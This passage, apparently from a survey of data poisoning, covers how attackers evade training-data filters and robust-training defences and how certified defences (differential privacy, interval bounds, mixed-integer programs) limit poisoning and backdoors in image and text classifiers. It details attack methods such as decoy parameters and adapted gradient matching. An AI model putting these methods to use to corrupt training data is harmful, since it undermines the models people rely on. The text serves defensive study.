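The slab filter fails because it measures distance along the line between the two class centres, which the poisons can rotate. Suppose the two classes are equally large and the attacker gives every poison the same label. With 30% poison, that class consists of 0.5n clean examples and 0.3n poisons, so the poisons make up 37.5% of it and move its centre 37.5% of the way towards them. When the centre moves sideways, the line rotates and the filter measures distance in the wrong direction. The attacker can then place poisons far beyond the other class's centre, where the original slab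 would have excluded them. The sphere filter still limits how far away they can be, but that limit alone is too loose. With 3% poison, the poisons make up less than 6% of the class, so its centre hardly moves.

### Attacks that get past common filters

The same three researchers then designed attacks against data filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They limited the attacker to 3% poisoned data and counted an attack as successful only if it worked against each of five filters. Every filter deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and slab filters with estimated centres. The loss filter trains a model on all the data and deletes the examples it fits worst. The nearest-neighbour filter deletes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The last filter finds the few directions that account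 for most of the variation in the data and deletes examples that lie far out in other directions.

An attacker can easily evade the nearest-neighbour filter by packing poisons closely together, so that they are one another's neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that this need not weaken the attack. For a two-class SVM or logistic regression, and a fixed feasible set that is convex (without dents or holes) for each class, the attacker can replace any set of poisons with copies of two points, one per class, and produce the same model weights. This takes no more copies than there were poisons, if fractions of a copy are allowed. Deleting duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

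The loss filter was harder to beat. An improved version of the 2017 attack reached only 10.0% error on Enron against it, because that attack selects examples with a high loss, which the filter removes. Koh and colleagues evaded the filter with decoy parameters, a set of weights that have a high test error but still fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker finds these weights by training on the clean data plus repeated copies of mislabelled test examples, then uses only poisons that have a low loss under the decoy weights and a high loss under the current ones. These poisons move the model towards the decoy weights, where their loss is low, so the filter keeps them. This attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%.

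A faster version relies on the gradients of all the training examples cancelling out at the minimum of a convex loss. The attacker solves directly for poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the decoy weights. This resembles gradient matching, except that the attacker has chosen the exact weights the learner should end up with. It took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, compared with 286 minutes for a gradient ascent method. Only adding test examples with flipped labels was much less effective, so control over the inputs seems to matter a great deal when the defender filters the data.

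The gradient-ascent attack had no appreciable effect on the digits and raised the error on Dogfish only to 8%. The 2017 bounds were low for these two datasets, so they correctly predicted where a new attack would have little effect. The first step in deriving the bounds relies on regularisation to keep the weights small, but regularisation can also help the attacker. On Enron, Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made attacks more damaging when the defender used the sphere filter, because the restricted model could no longer fit both the poisoned and the clean data.

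They doubt that better outlier detection would solve the problem, since for many kinds of data an attacker can skew the averages with examples that look plausible. Part of the problem is that the loss has no upper limit. If the defender could directly minimise the number of training mistakes, an attacker who controlled a fraction ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set. That is about 3 percentage points for 3% poison, whereas the error on Enron rose by 21. But minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally hard, so learners use substitutes such as the hinge loss.

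Recent attacks still get past filters by keeping poisons close to normal data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that such attacks defeat three defences for models that predict a number, including Sever, a method based on robust gradient estimation. With enough poison, clean examples can have larger errors than poisons, so a filter that deletes the examples with the largest errors removes clean ones instead. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested a targeted attack on malware detectors. Deleting the most suspicious 5% of each class gave limited protection, because the poisons were valid program files with features close to those of ordinary files.

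### Why some datasets resist poisoning

The digits and Enron differ in how hard they are to poison, which raises the question of what makes a dataset robust. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best known untargeted attacks on linear models with no filter. They argue that earlier evaluations had flaws, such as the use of invalid inputs as poisons in the 2017 and 2018 papers.

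Their explanation uses three quantities, all measured along the direction of the clean model's weights. Separation is the distance between the two classes' averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and room is the distance between the two most extreme inputs the attacker may use. The table gives their results for SVMs with 3% poison.

| Dataset | Error without attack | Increase under attack (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
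|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A model's accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Adult, a table of personal records, has by far the highest error without an attack but is hard to make worse. Deleting the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary almost eliminates the clean error and leaves the dataset just as easy to poison. (Suya and colleagues calculated the two ratios only on test examples that the clean model got right, which matters mainly for Adult.)

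They also proved a bound that explains part of the pattern. For the hinge loss, the error under the best possible attack is at most

clean loss + ε × (1 + room).

This bound is U(θ) at the clean model's weights, with the worst loss replaced by a simpler upper limit. The first term is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and the second is limited when the attacker can place poisoned points only in a small region.

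A filter helps by reducing the attacker's room. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters raised the ratio of separation to room from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8% with the filters, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without them. Better features may help more. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from several networks trained for different lengths of time. The better the network, the less damage the attacks did, and the correlation between damage and each ratio was −0.98. Relying on better features assumes that nobody has poisoned the network that supplies them. The evidence is also mostly correlational, and the ratios cannot predict how much damage the best attack would do.

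### What this means for one chosen picture

A bound on average loss, like any distributional certificate, could still let the attacker make a CIFAR-10 network label one picture of a bird as a dog. To rule out any mistake on the 10,000 test pictures, the bound on average hinge loss would have to be below 0.0001. The defender also cannot apply the method to the bird alone, because the method's first step replaces test loss with average training loss, which makes sense only when the test inputs are a fair sample of the same kind of data.

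The Dogfish certificate limits the error in telling dogs from fish to 10%, even if the attacker adds 540 poisons. The single-poison attack by Shafahi and colleagues, on the same task with the same kind of features and the same number of clean training images, stays well within that limit because it needs to cause only one extra mistake. They did not use an outlier filter, and a slab filter might have deleted a poison with fish features and the label "dog". But the certificate holds whether or not the filter catches that poison, so it gives no assurance to the owner of the image the attacker chose.

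Guarantees for single predictions are also harder to calculate, even for linear models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can change only training labels. They proved that finding exactly how much of this poisoning a test prediction can withstand is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Instead, they calculated lower and upper limits on that amount.

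Shafahi and colleagues' experiment retrained only the last layer of a network, which is a convex problem. The bound fails when all the layers are trained, because that problem is not convex. The argument that the trained model's loss cannot exceed U(θ) assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, but a deep network may settle in a poor local minimum, and an attacker could choose poisons that lead it there. The feasible example with the largest loss is also hard to find when the model is not linear. Later certificates for neural networks use other techniques, which Sosnin and colleagues class as incomplete.

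Even a valid limit on a deep network's training loss would do little to show whether the attack on the bird had worked, because a network that also fits the clean-label poisons can have a training loss close to zero either way.

The last difficulty is that the defender needs the clean data to calculate U(θ). Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the bound for comparing defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed model. Someone who collects pictures from the web could check them by hand, but *SAGE* reports that 48 professional annotators, who inspected the results of 16 attacks, missed over 86% of the poisons that altered inputs and left labels intact. If such poisons are already in the supposedly clean set, the calculation treats them as genuine data, and the bound covers only the damage from further poisons. The bound also assumes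 that the attacker only adds examples and does not alter pictures already in the training set.

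## Training rules that limit the influence of each example

The bound on training loss does not apply to deep networks, but a defender can change the training rule so that a few examples cannot change the parameters much. Researchers have tried deleting examples with unusual gradients, capping every gradient and adding noise, and training on simulated poisons. Of these, only capping gradients and adding noise gives a pointwise certificate for a deep network.

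### How far one example moves a model

The standard estimate of an example's pull is the influence function. Suppose the parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss over n training examples. Now give one more example z a small weight w, so that the learner minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + w ℓ(z, θ).

As w rises from zero, the solution moves at the rate

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Here ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how steeply that loss curves. The same gradient moves the parameters further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. Adding z once means setting w to 1/n, and deleting an existing example means setting it to −1/n. The loss on a test example z_t therefore changes, when z is added, by about

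−(1/n) ∇ℓ(z_t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, credit Koh and Liang (2017) with using this function to estimate how deleting one training example changes a model. Later researchers used it to construct poisons, since an estimate of which examples matter most helps an attacker at least as much as a defender.

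The influence function estimates the effect of a given example but does not limit the effect of examples that an attacker might choose. For instance, a model with a single parameter θ, fitted by minimising the squared error on 100 numbers close to zero, sets θ to their average. If an attacker adds the number 1,000, the formula predicts that the average will rise by about 10, and it actually rises by about 9.9. The estimate is good, but the attacker could move the average much further by adding a million instead.

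The estimate is also local, because it assumes that the curvature H stays the same, whereas a large group of poisons changes the curvature as well as the solution. Examples can also mask one another. If two identical examples hold a decision boundary in place, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both moves the boundary a long way. Adding up the separate estimates then gives the wrong answer. In a deep network, H may not have an inverse, and training usually stops somewhere other than an exact minimum.

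### Robust averages of gradients

A poisoned example can affect training only through its gradient, so a defender can look for outliers among the gradients instead of the inputs. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) built Sever on this idea. Sever trains a model, computes the gradient of every training example and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction. It deletes examples with high scores, retrains, and repeats until the remaining gradients don't vary unusually widely in any direction.

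The reason this works is a short calculation. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples are poisons, and their average gradient lies a distance a from the clean average in some direction. They shift the overall average by about Δ = εa. They also add about εa² to the variance in that direction, which is the same as Δ²/ε. If the filter keeps the variance within a constant multiple of σ², where σ² is the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction, then

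Δ ≤ C σ √ε

for some constant C. With 1% poison the shift is at most about a tenth of σ, times the constant.

The main advantage of this bound is that it doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A filter that only checks the length of each gradient does much worse. If the clean gradients vary by σ in each of 10,000 directions, a typical one lies about 100σ from the average. Poisons at that distance would pass the filter, but if they made up 1% of the examples and all pointed the same way, they could shift the average by σ.

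A limit on the gradient error leads to a limit on the model's error, provided the loss is well behaved. Sever's guarantee is that it stops at a point where the gradient of the clean loss is small, of order σ√ε. For a convex loss, the excess over the lowest possible clean loss is at most the size of that gradient times the distance to the best parameters. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, instead replaced the ordinary average with a robust one at every step of gradient descent. If the robust average is wrong by at most β and the step size is s, then

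‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖ ≤ κ ‖θ_t − θ*‖ + sβ,

where θ* is the best set of parameters and κ is a number below 1 that depends on the curvature of the loss. Each step shrinks the old error and adds a little new error, so the distance from θ* settles at no more than sβ/(1 − κ).

These results assume that the clean gradients have limited variance wherever the algorithm evaluates them, that there are enough clean examples to estimate that variance, and that ε is small. The convergence result of Prasad and colleagues also assumes a loss that curves upwards in every direction. A deep network's loss doesn't curve this way, and a point where its gradient is small may still be a bad solution.

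The √ε cannot be improved without stronger assumptions, because genuine data can look exactly like an attack. Suppose 1% of the clean examples have gradients ten standard deviations from the rest, perhaps because they show an unusual breed of dog. They add no more variance than the assumption allows. A learner can't tell whether an attacker put such a group there, so it will be wrong in one case or the other.

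Clean-label poisons are well suited to evading these filters. One attack makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label a chosen bird as a dog by altering 500 dog pictures out of 50,000. It uses gradient matching, which requires the combined gradient of the poisons to point the same way as the gradient of the bird labelled as a dog. To match the size of that gradient as well, each poison has to contribute only a five-hundredth of it, which can be lost in the ordinary variation among dog pictures. The filter still keeps the average gradient close to the clean one, as its theorem guarantees, but the attack doesn't need to move the average far. The regression attacks that defeated Sever likewise kept their poisons close to normal data.

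The guarantee is also distributional, so it doesn't cover the bird in particular.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differential privacy is a way of training on personal records without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. It requires the training algorithm M to be random, and to behave almost the same way when one example is added or removed. Formally, M has privacy parameter ε if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible trained models,

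P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that no single example has much effect on which model training produces, and a defender against poisoning wants this too. (This ε is unrelated to the fraction of poisoned data.)

The usual algorithm for deep networks is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it

- picks a random batch, including each training example with a small probability γ;
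- shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C;
- adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC;
- moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the result.

Clipping limits how much a poisoned example can contribute to each training step. Clipping alone is not enough for a proof, since small changes repeated over thousands of steps may still move the parameters far. Adding noise makes a proof possible because it spreads the outcome of training over many possible models, and a few clipped gradients can change the probability of each outcome only slightly.

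To turn privacy into a certificate, change the training set one example at a time. Each change multiplies any probability by at most e^ε and at least e^−ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε) and at least e^(−kε). This property is called group privacy. For a test picture x, let p_A be the probability that a model trained on D answers A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, B. After k insertions or deletions,

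p′_A ≥ e^(−kε) p_A and p′_B ≤ e^(kε) p_B.

Class A is still ahead if the lower limit on p′_A exceeds the upper limit on p′_B, which means

p_A > e^(2kε) p_B.

With ε = 0.5 and k = 3, the exponent is 3, so the ratio has to exceed about 20. When there are only two classes, this means A needs just over 95% of the probability. But in that case p′_A = 1 − p′_B, so it is enough to show that p′_B stays below one half. This holds if p_B is below e^(−kε)/2, which lowers the requirement on p_A to 88.8%.

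| Insertions or deletions (k), with ε = 0.5 | Required ratio p_A / p_B | Required p_A with two classes, from the ratio | Required p_A with two classes, better argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

The required ratio grows exponentially with the number of poisons, and an altered picture counts as two changes. For three clean-label poisons, k = 6 and the required ratio is above 400. To withstand more poisons, the defender must lower ε by adding more noise, training for fewer steps or using smaller batches, which usually makes the model less accurate.

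The certificate applies to the class that the training algorithm chooses most often, so the defender has to train many models and take a vote. A defender who deploys a single private model gets a weaker guarantee. If p_A is 95% for a given picture, three poisoned examples at ε = 0.5 could raise the chance of misclassifying it from 5% to 22%.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, had already applied group privacy to averages. For any non-negative quantity that depends on the trained model, k changes to the data alter its expected value by a factor of at most e^(kε). The same three poisons as before can therefore raise an expected test error of 5% to at most 22%, now averaged over the test set. They also designed attacks on private learners and found them effective once the attacker could poison enough examples, as expected given that the bound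 loosens exponentially with k.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisons tend to have longer gradients than clean examples, pointing in different directions, and proposed "gradient shaping", a defence that limits both differences. They used DP-SGD to do this, and in their experiments it made models more robust to several attacks even with so little noise that its privacy guarantee was meaningless. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but an ε too large to give meaningful privacy is also too large to give a meaningful certificate. At ε = 10, certifying against a single poison already requires a ratio of nearly 500 million. Gradient shaping would also have less effect on poisons whose gradients are similar to those of clean examples in length and direction.

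### How large a radius private training can certify

The simple calculation above assumes a fixed ε. DP-SGD satisfies only a looser definition, in which

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a small allowance for rare outcomes. The size of the certified radius then depends heavily on how carefully one adds up the effect of thousands of noisy steps and several poisons.

Rényi privacy, a common tool, bounds a kind of average of the ratio between the two probabilities instead of its largest value. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie et al., 2022) applies it to federated learning, where many users jointly train a model and an attacker may control everything that some users contribute. Extending the guarantee from one user to k users multiplies the Rényi parameter by 3^k, or 27 for three users. It also halves the order of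 the average k times, which weakens the guarantee further. Because this conversion is so loose, the guarantee loses much of the protection that the noise provides.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, aimed to tighten the conversion for DP-SGD and to give pointwise certificates instead of the averages given by Ma and colleagues. They predicted either the class that the trained models choose most often or the class with the highest average score. They reported certified radii more than twice as large as those of earlier methods on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, another collection of small greyscale images.

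That comparison now looks unreliable. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, found an error in the group-privacy theorem behind it. The theorem assumes that r poisons together can change the sum of gradients by no more than one clipped gradient, but if all r land in the same batch, they can change it by r clipped gradients. The corrected theorem divides the noise level by r, so with ten poisons, a noise level of 3 counts as only 0.3 in the proof.

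The correction is also flawed. It is too pessimistic because it treats every batch that contains any poison as if it contained all of them. With 50,000 pictures and batches of about 128, each picture has a 0.256% chance of being in a given batch. If ten of the pictures are poisoned, a batch has about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one, and roughly 99% of the batches that do will contain only one.

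Saxena and colleagues avoid both problems by using the privacy profile, a function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. They compute it from the actual distribution of the number of poisons in a batch, and combine the profiles of all the steps numerically. The prediction is stable if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

The left-hand term is a lower bound on p′_A and the other is a lower bound on 1 − p′_B, so if they sum to more than 1, p′_A is still greater than p′_B. The search also covers negative values of ε. For an algorithm with a fixed privacy parameter and no δ, the condition is at least as good as the rule p_A > e^(2kε) p_B, and it also gives the better argument for two classes.

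The defender must check the condition for every way of dividing R changes into insertions and deletions, which makes R + 1 cases. Saxena and colleagues show that the resulting certificate is the best possible for DP-SGD if the proof treats the network as a black box. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it gave higher certified accuracy than the Rényi analysis.

A rough calculation with their CIFAR-10 settings gives an idea of the radii involved. They used a noise level of σ = 3 and trained for 8 passes through the data, which is 3,125 steps. They observed that each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ. After T steps, distinguishing the clean training set from one with R changes is then about as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are

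R γ √T / σ ≈ 0.048 R

apart. If 95% of models answer A and 5% answer B, the prediction is stable while this distance is below 1.645, so the radius is 34. Four times as many training steps would halve it.

The number of models also limits the radius, because the defender has to estimate p_A from a sample. If 100 models out of 100 answer A, the most one can claim with 99.9% confidence is that p_A exceeds 93.3%, for a radius of 31. A thousand unanimous models would raise the radius to 51. (Training them is expensive, though a defender can do it in parallel.)

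A radius of 34 would protect the bird against any attack that alters 17 pictures, whether or not their labels are correct and however the attacker computed the changes. Gradient matching used 500 altered pictures, about thirty times as many. The certificate is valid against clean-label attacks, but its radius is too small to cover the ones that researchers have shown to work on networks trained from scratch.

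Saxena and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which helps keep accuracy up when training is noisy. But the privacy guarantee covers only the data used after pretraining, so it would not cover poison in the pretraining data.

The same method extends to backdoors. The defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test image, computes a privacy profile for that step, and combines it with the profile of the training run. The certificate then covers an attacker who changes up to R training examples and makes a small change to the test image. It may not cover a conspicuous trigger, which can exceed the limit on that change.

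### Training on simulated poisons

The remaining approach borrows from adversarial training, the main practical defence against altered test inputs. Ordinary adversarial training solves

minimise over θ: the average over i of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₀ of ℓ( F(xᵢ + δ, θ), yᵢ ) ].

In the inner step, the learner finds, for each picture, the small change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer step, it trains on the changed pictures with their correct labels. During training, δ can change each pixel by at most ε₀.

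Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced the inner step with a poisoning attack. The learner splits each batch into pretend poisons and pretend targets. It alters the poisons, within a pixel limit, so that training on them would cause mistakes on the targets, then takes an ordinary training step on both groups with their true labels. For example, a dog picture may be altered to make the network classify a particular bird as a dog. That bird is in the same batch, labelled "bird", so the network is repeatedly trained to distinguish the two even when their features or gradients are close. They report that, for a given level of protection, this method reduces accuracy less than DP-SGD does.

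The method gives no certificate because its inner step is only a short search over a deep network. The search finds some harmful poisons but may miss worse ones, so the loss the learner trains on is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certificate like that of Steinhardt and colleagues needs an upper bound. The simulated targets also come from the training set, whereas the attacker's target does not.

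Ordinary adversarial training has some resistance to poisons too, but an attacker who expects it can adapt. Zhang and colleagues modified gradient matching for that purpose. Standard gradient-matching poisons come from a network with ordinary training, and adversarial training replaces each poison with a changed version whose gradient may point elsewhere. The adapted attack starts by adversarially training a substitute network, and then chooses the pixel changes δᵢ to minimise

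−λ ℓ( F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ), yᵢ ) + mismatch( g_target, g_poison ),

where θ now holds the substitute's parameters and λ sets the balance. The mismatch term does the same job as in the original attack. The other term raises the loss on the poison itself as far as possible. If that loss is already near its maximum, the learner's inner step has little left to change, and the gradient stays roughly as the attacker designed it.

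With 4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16, the adapted attack succeeded in 62.5% of 40 runs on ResNet-18, the same architecture as the substitute model. The learner had prepared for changes of up to 2. The original *Witches' Brew* attack never succeeded. On TinyImageNet, with only 0.5% of the data poisoned, the adapted attack succeeded 97.5% of the time and the original 32.5%. Two faster or gentler variants of adversarial training did not help much, since the adapted attack still succeeded 56.7% of the time on CIFAR-10.

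The attack failed in all ten CIFAR-10 runs on VGG11, an architecture the attacker had not used, unless the attacker could also alter the target picture slightly. To work on an unaltered target, it needs larger pixel changes than the learner prepares for. Its success also depended on the length of training. One poisoned set, with 1% of the data altered, never fooled a network trained for 40 passes but always succeeded after 80, when the network had begun to overfit. Stopping training early may therefore make a learner safer, though that evidence comes from a single target.

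These poisons defeated ordinary adversarial training, which simulates altered test inputs. Zhang and colleagues did not test them on networks trained with simulated poisons, so the result doesn't show that Geiping and colleagues' defence fails.

Proving that a model is robust to altered test inputs does not protect it against poisoning. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes a clean-label attack that slightly changes training pictures from one class so that the trained model has small certified radii on clean test pictures of that class. The attack targets three training methods designed to make those radii large. Each certificate may still be correct for the poisoned model, but it guarantees stability only against changes to the test picture, not to the training data.

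## Following every possible poisoned training run

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate which models an attacker could make ordinary training produce. Their method does not need the noise at every step or the vote among many models that a certificate from private training requires. While the network trains, they maintain a lower and an upper limit on every parameter, wide enough to contain the parameters that any poisoned set within the budget would produce. If every network inside the limits gives a test picture the same label, that prediction has a pointwise certificate.

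Write M(D) for the parameters that result from training on D, and let Θ be a region that contains M(D′) for every D′ within the budget. Then for any measure of harm J,

max over D′ of J(M(D′)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ).

The left side covers more poisoned sets than anyone could try. The right side covers a region of parameters. Researchers who verify networks against altered test inputs already have tools for bounding a network's behaviour over a region. The certificate holds for one random seed and for fixed settings such as the learning rate, which the attacker may know but can't change.

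### One step of the calculation

The method, Abstract Gradient Training, starts with a region that contains only the starting parameters. It then repeats four operations for each batch of b examples:

1. Pass each example through the network with every weight replaced by its interval, which gives an interval for each neuron's output.
2. Work backwards through the network in the same way to get limits on each example's gradient. Do this once for the example as it stands, with upper limit gᵢ, and once for an example whose input may move by ε and whose label may move by ν, with upper limit g̃ᵢ.
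3. Add up the limits. For each parameter, the average gradient is at most (1/b) × [ Σᵢ gᵢ + the n largest values of g̃ᵢ − gᵢ ], because the attacker can alter only n examples. The lower limit works the same way.
4. Update the interval. The new lower end is the old lower end minus the learning rate times the upper limit on the gradient, and the new upper end is the old upper end minus the learning rate times the lower limit.

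For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ predicts θx and trains on the squared error (θx − y)², whose gradient is 2x(θx − y). The batch has three examples with x = 1 and y = 2, and one with x = 2 and y = 4. The learning rate is 0.1 and training starts at θ = 0. The attacker may change one input by up to 0.1 but may not change the labels, so this is a small clean-label attack.

At θ = 0 the four gradients are −4, −4, −4 and −16. Their average is −7, and clean training moves θ to 0.7. By altering the fourth input, the attacker can change its gradient by up to 0.8, more than they could with any other example. The average then lies between −7.2 and −6.8, so θ lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

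In the second step the weight is already uncertain, so even the unaltered examples have a range of gradients.

| Example | Gradient if unaltered | Gradient if altered |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 (three of these) | −2.64 to −2.56 | −3.05 to −2.17 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | −10.56 to −10.24 | −11.37 to −9.45 |

The unaltered gradients sum to between −18.48 and −17.92. Altering the fourth example lowers the lower bound by 0.81 and raises the upper bound by 0.79, so the average gradient lies between −4.82 and −4.28. The new interval for θ runs from 0.68 + 0.428 = 1.108 to 0.72 + 0.482 = 1.202.

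Suppose training stops here, and the model answers A if θx is below 1 and B otherwise. For a test input of 0.8, θx lies between 0.89 and 0.96, so the answer A is certified. For an input of 0.85, the range is 0.94 to 1.02, so the answer is not certified, even though no attack could change it. Running the two training steps on the altered data shows that the attacker can only reach weights between 1.135 and 1.173, and 0.85 × 1.173 is just below 1.

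If the attacker can replace examples with anything, the gradient of a replacement can be arbitrarily large. In this case, Sosnin and colleagues clip every component of every gradient to between −κ and κ, so n replacements add at most nκ/b to each component of the average. The defender has to apply the same clipping in the real training run, and this is the only case where the method changes how the network trains.

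### Why the intervals widen

The interval in the example was 0.04 wide after one step and 0.094 wide after two. New poison accounts for only part of the growth. Without new poison in the second step, training would move any weight θ to 0.65θ + 0.7, and an interval of width 0.04 would shrink to 0.026. The algorithm calculates 0.054 instead, because it combines the lowest weight with the gradient for the highest. Ten steps without new poison would multiply the calculated width by about 20, while the true width would shrink to less than a fiftieth of its original size.

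A network with many weights also loosens the bounds in other ways. The algorithm picks the n most harmful examples separately for each parameter, though a real attacker has to choose the same n for all of them. It also allows for n altered examples in every batch, because all n might fall into the same one, even though the certificate covers only n in the whole training set. Errors also build up from layer to layer, and interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. To limit this, Sosnin and colleagues adapted CROWN, a method that follows linear relations between neurons instead of plain intervals. It gave tighter bounds for deeper networks but sometimes looser ones for shallow, broad networks, so they calculate both and keep the tighter bound.

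Larger batches tighten the bounds most directly, because the same n poisons then make up a smaller share of each average. Making fewer passes through the data also tightens them. A lower learning rate makes the bounds widen more slowly, but it also slows learning. In tests on household electricity use, wider and deeper networks both had looser bounds. The usual loss for classification with many classes has especially loose interval bounds, so the method works better for predicting a number or choosing between two classes.

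Flipped labels widen the intervals more than small changes to inputs do. For a network with 128 hidden neurons and two-dimensional data, allowing five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as allowing 200 altered inputs. A flip moves the label from 0 to 1, while an altered input moves only by ε. This favours certificates against clean-label attacks, at least for classifiers, because these attacks alter inputs without flipping labels.

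### What interval bounds have certified

In the electricity test, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons trained on batches of 10,000 examples. The bound on its squared error was still informative when the attacker could change every training example within a small limit.

The most relevant experiment for clean-label poisoning used OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans. Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a small convolutional network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out Drusen, the rarest abnormal class. They then retrained only the last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing Drusen, and assumed an attacker might have altered some of the Drusen scans. When the attacker could change only the inputs, certified accuracy stayed above the pretrained network's accuracy until roughly 500 scans per batch could change by more than 0.02 per pixel. If pixel values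 run from 0 to 1, that is about 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When the attacker could only flip labels, the limit was about 600 scans, a fifth of the Drusen scans in each batch.

Gradient matching also altered 500 pictures on CIFAR-10, but the two results are not comparable, because that attack worked on networks trained from scratch. The retinal experiment is closer to the transfer-learning setting of feature collision. Its certificate depends on a pretraining method that limits how far a small change in pixels can move a scan in feature space. As with private training, the certificate does not cover poison in the pretraining data.

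Backdoor attacks, in which the attacker can also alter the test scan, were harder to certify against. A change of 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%, mostly because the network was sensitive to altered test inputs even without poison. For arbitrary replacements, the paper reports that increasing κ raises certified accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy. This presumably refers to stronger clipping, which means a smaller κ, because a larger κ widens the interval in the method's own formula.

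On MNIST with flipped labels, Abstract Gradient Training certified more than the randomised smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues only for small numbers of flips. It never certified more than Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models, but it took seconds, while Deep Partition Aggregation took about 20 hours.

### From intervals to an exact answer

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measured how much wider the interval is than the range that attacks can actually produce. They trained a support vector machine with ten parameters on 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, and let the attacker flip one label. There were only 128 possible attacks, so they could run them all and compare the results with the calculated limits.

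They replaced interval arithmetic with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such a program can represent a training step exactly, and it can represent several steps at once, which preserves the information about which weights and gradients belong together. The linear relaxation, a version that needs less computation, lets the whole-number variables take fractional values and replaces products of variables with straight-line limits. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals after 14 training steps.

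| Steps handled together | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 | 311.3 | 198.5 |
| 3 | – | 275.4 | 79.0 |
| 5 | – | 243.7 | 52.2 |
| 7 | – | 228.5 | 65.1 |
| 14 (all) | – | 207.7 | 15.3 |

The intervals are 22 times as wide as the exact answer. More than half of the excess comes from treating the steps one at a time, since even solving each step exactly leaves a total width of 198.5. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) uses mixed-integer programs in this step-by-step way. The rise between five and seven steps probably reflects the one-hour time limit for each subproblem. The intervals take 2.2 seconds to compute, while the exact program over all 14 steps takes 54 minutes.

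At a total width of 15.3, each limit is reached by some label flip. The defender's check on predictions is still slightly loose, because the region includes combinations of parameter values that no single attack produces.

Sosnin and colleagues removed this last gap in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the attack, the training run and the test as one program. A variable sᵢ, equal to 0 or 1, records whether the attacker alters example i. The constraints

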